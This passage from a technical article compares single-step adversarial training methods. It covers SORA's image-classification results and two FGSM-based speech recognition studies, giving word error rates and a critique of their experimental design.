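SORA's advantage is largest on PathMNIST, a data set of medical images with fine textures. At ε = 8 it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the figures were 18.6%, 15.5% and 0.0%, respectively. SORA also had the highest clean accuracy of the three on both data sets. The researchers kept each method's settings fixed across data sets, which puts methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. But they report that a search for better settings found none that made those methods work on PathMNIST without hurting their results elsewhere.

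On PathMNIST, SORA's robustness appears to come mostly from its adaptive step, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the benefit of varying the perturbation. In their test, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%. On CIFAR-10, SORA took the maximum step almost throughout, so its step size adapted very little.

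### FGSM examples as training data for speech

In speech recognition, researchers first used FGSM training mainly to cope with ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues trained a convolutional network to assign each frame to one of about 2,000 classes of speech sound. An older recogniser had aligned the training transcripts with the audio, so every frame had a known label and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy. This makes the task much closer to image classification than CTC is. For each batch, they updated the network on the original features, computed FGSM perturbations of those features and updated it again on the perturbed copies.

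Their main test was Aurora-4, a collection of read newspaper sentences with added noise and recordings from a second type of microphone. The WERs were:

| Test recordings | Ordinary training | With FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Different microphone | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, different microphone | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| All | 11.05% | 9.49% |

Training on single-step adversarial examples helped most on the hardest recordings and made recognition of clean speech slightly worse. On CHiME-4, which has recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, the word error rate fell from 30.6% to 28.8% with real noise and from 26.6% to 25.2% with simulated noise.

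Sun and colleagues also compared FGSM with random perturbations of the same size, using a network that learned partly from the outputs of a second network trained on clean versions of the same recordings. The first network's WER on Aurora-4 was 9.70%. Adding FGSM examples to its training lowered this to 8.50%, while adding randomly perturbed examples lowered it only to 9.48%. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters in training for speech too, even when the aim is to handle natural noise. The paper does not test the networks under attack, so we can't tell whether they became harder to fool with adversarial examples.

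### Perturbations from CTC and attention

*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) did test for both. The recogniser has one encoder and two outputs, one using CTC and the other an attention decoder that generates the text one token at a time. Each output has its own loss and therefore its own FGSM perturbation.

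They computed the perturbations from the recogniser's own transcript instead of the correct one, to avoid label leaking. A single step made from the correct label can be so predictable that a network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. For the attention output, they summed the gradients over short windows that slide along the sentence, because they expected the gradient of the whole sentence to blur local effects.

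On a synthetic recording of "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers", the CTC perturbation produced a character error rate of 41.3%, the attention perturbation 54.3%, and an equal mixture of the two 34.8%. The mixture may be weaker because the two sign patterns cancel wherever they disagree. The comparison covers only two sentences, and the error rates are hard to interpret. In the transcript printed for the attention perturbation, only about a third of the letters are wrong, so the rate may count errors in pieces of text longer than single characters.

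For adversarial training, they trained normally for five epochs and then, for five more, added adversarial copies to about one batch in twenty. They varied ε at random, as SORA later varied the step size for images. The table gives WER on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, using both outputs and no language model:

| Training | Ordinary test | FGSM attack | Noise at 30 dB | Noise at 5 dB |
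|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.6% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| Attention examples | 16.9% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| Mixed examples | 16.5% | 58.6% | 18.7% | 65.8% |

The reported gains are mostly in resistance to the attack, and the gains on ordinary speech and in noise are much smaller. Adding the CTC perturbation to the training examples made little difference, and nobody trained on CTC perturbations alone.

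It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from adversarial training. The baseline was a ready-made model with 50 million weights, while the adversarially trained models had 14 million and a different number of layers. The table lacks the right comparison, a 14-million-weight model trained without adversarial examples. The test attack was also the same kind the models were trained on, a single step computed from the attention output.

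### Whether a speech recogniser would collapse unnoticed

Neither speech experiment could have revealed catastrophic overfitting. Sun and colleagues ran no attack, and a recogniser that had overfitted in this way could still have done very well on the single-step test in the 2020 study. Detecting the problem requires an iterative attack, such as the 50-step one that *TransferBreaker* used on its adversarially fine-tuned CTC models.

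Single-step training may work less well for fine-tuning a finished speech recogniser. The CIFAR-10 network that collapsed began training with a gradient alignment of 0.85, and for more than 20 epochs single-step attacks were nearly as damaging as multi-step ones. A finished recogniser may not start with that advantage. On the ordinarily trained Conformer, a single step was so much weaker than PGD that FGSM examples would have been far from the worst case from the first batch. DeepSpeech 2 looks like a safer candidate because the gap was much smaller.

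Both speech studies also perturbed the spectral features instead of the waveform. This bypasses the square and the logarithm, so even if single-step training worked on these features, it might not work on raw audio.

Wong and colleagues' check for image classifiers would be easy to adapt to speech. After each epoch, they ran five steps of PGD on one training batch and stopped training if the accuracy had suddenly dropped. A speech developer could compare the WER under a one-step attack with the WER under an attack of several steps. The cosine that SORA tracks takes less computation but is harder to interpret with CTC, because a change in the preferred alignment can also change the gradient's direction.
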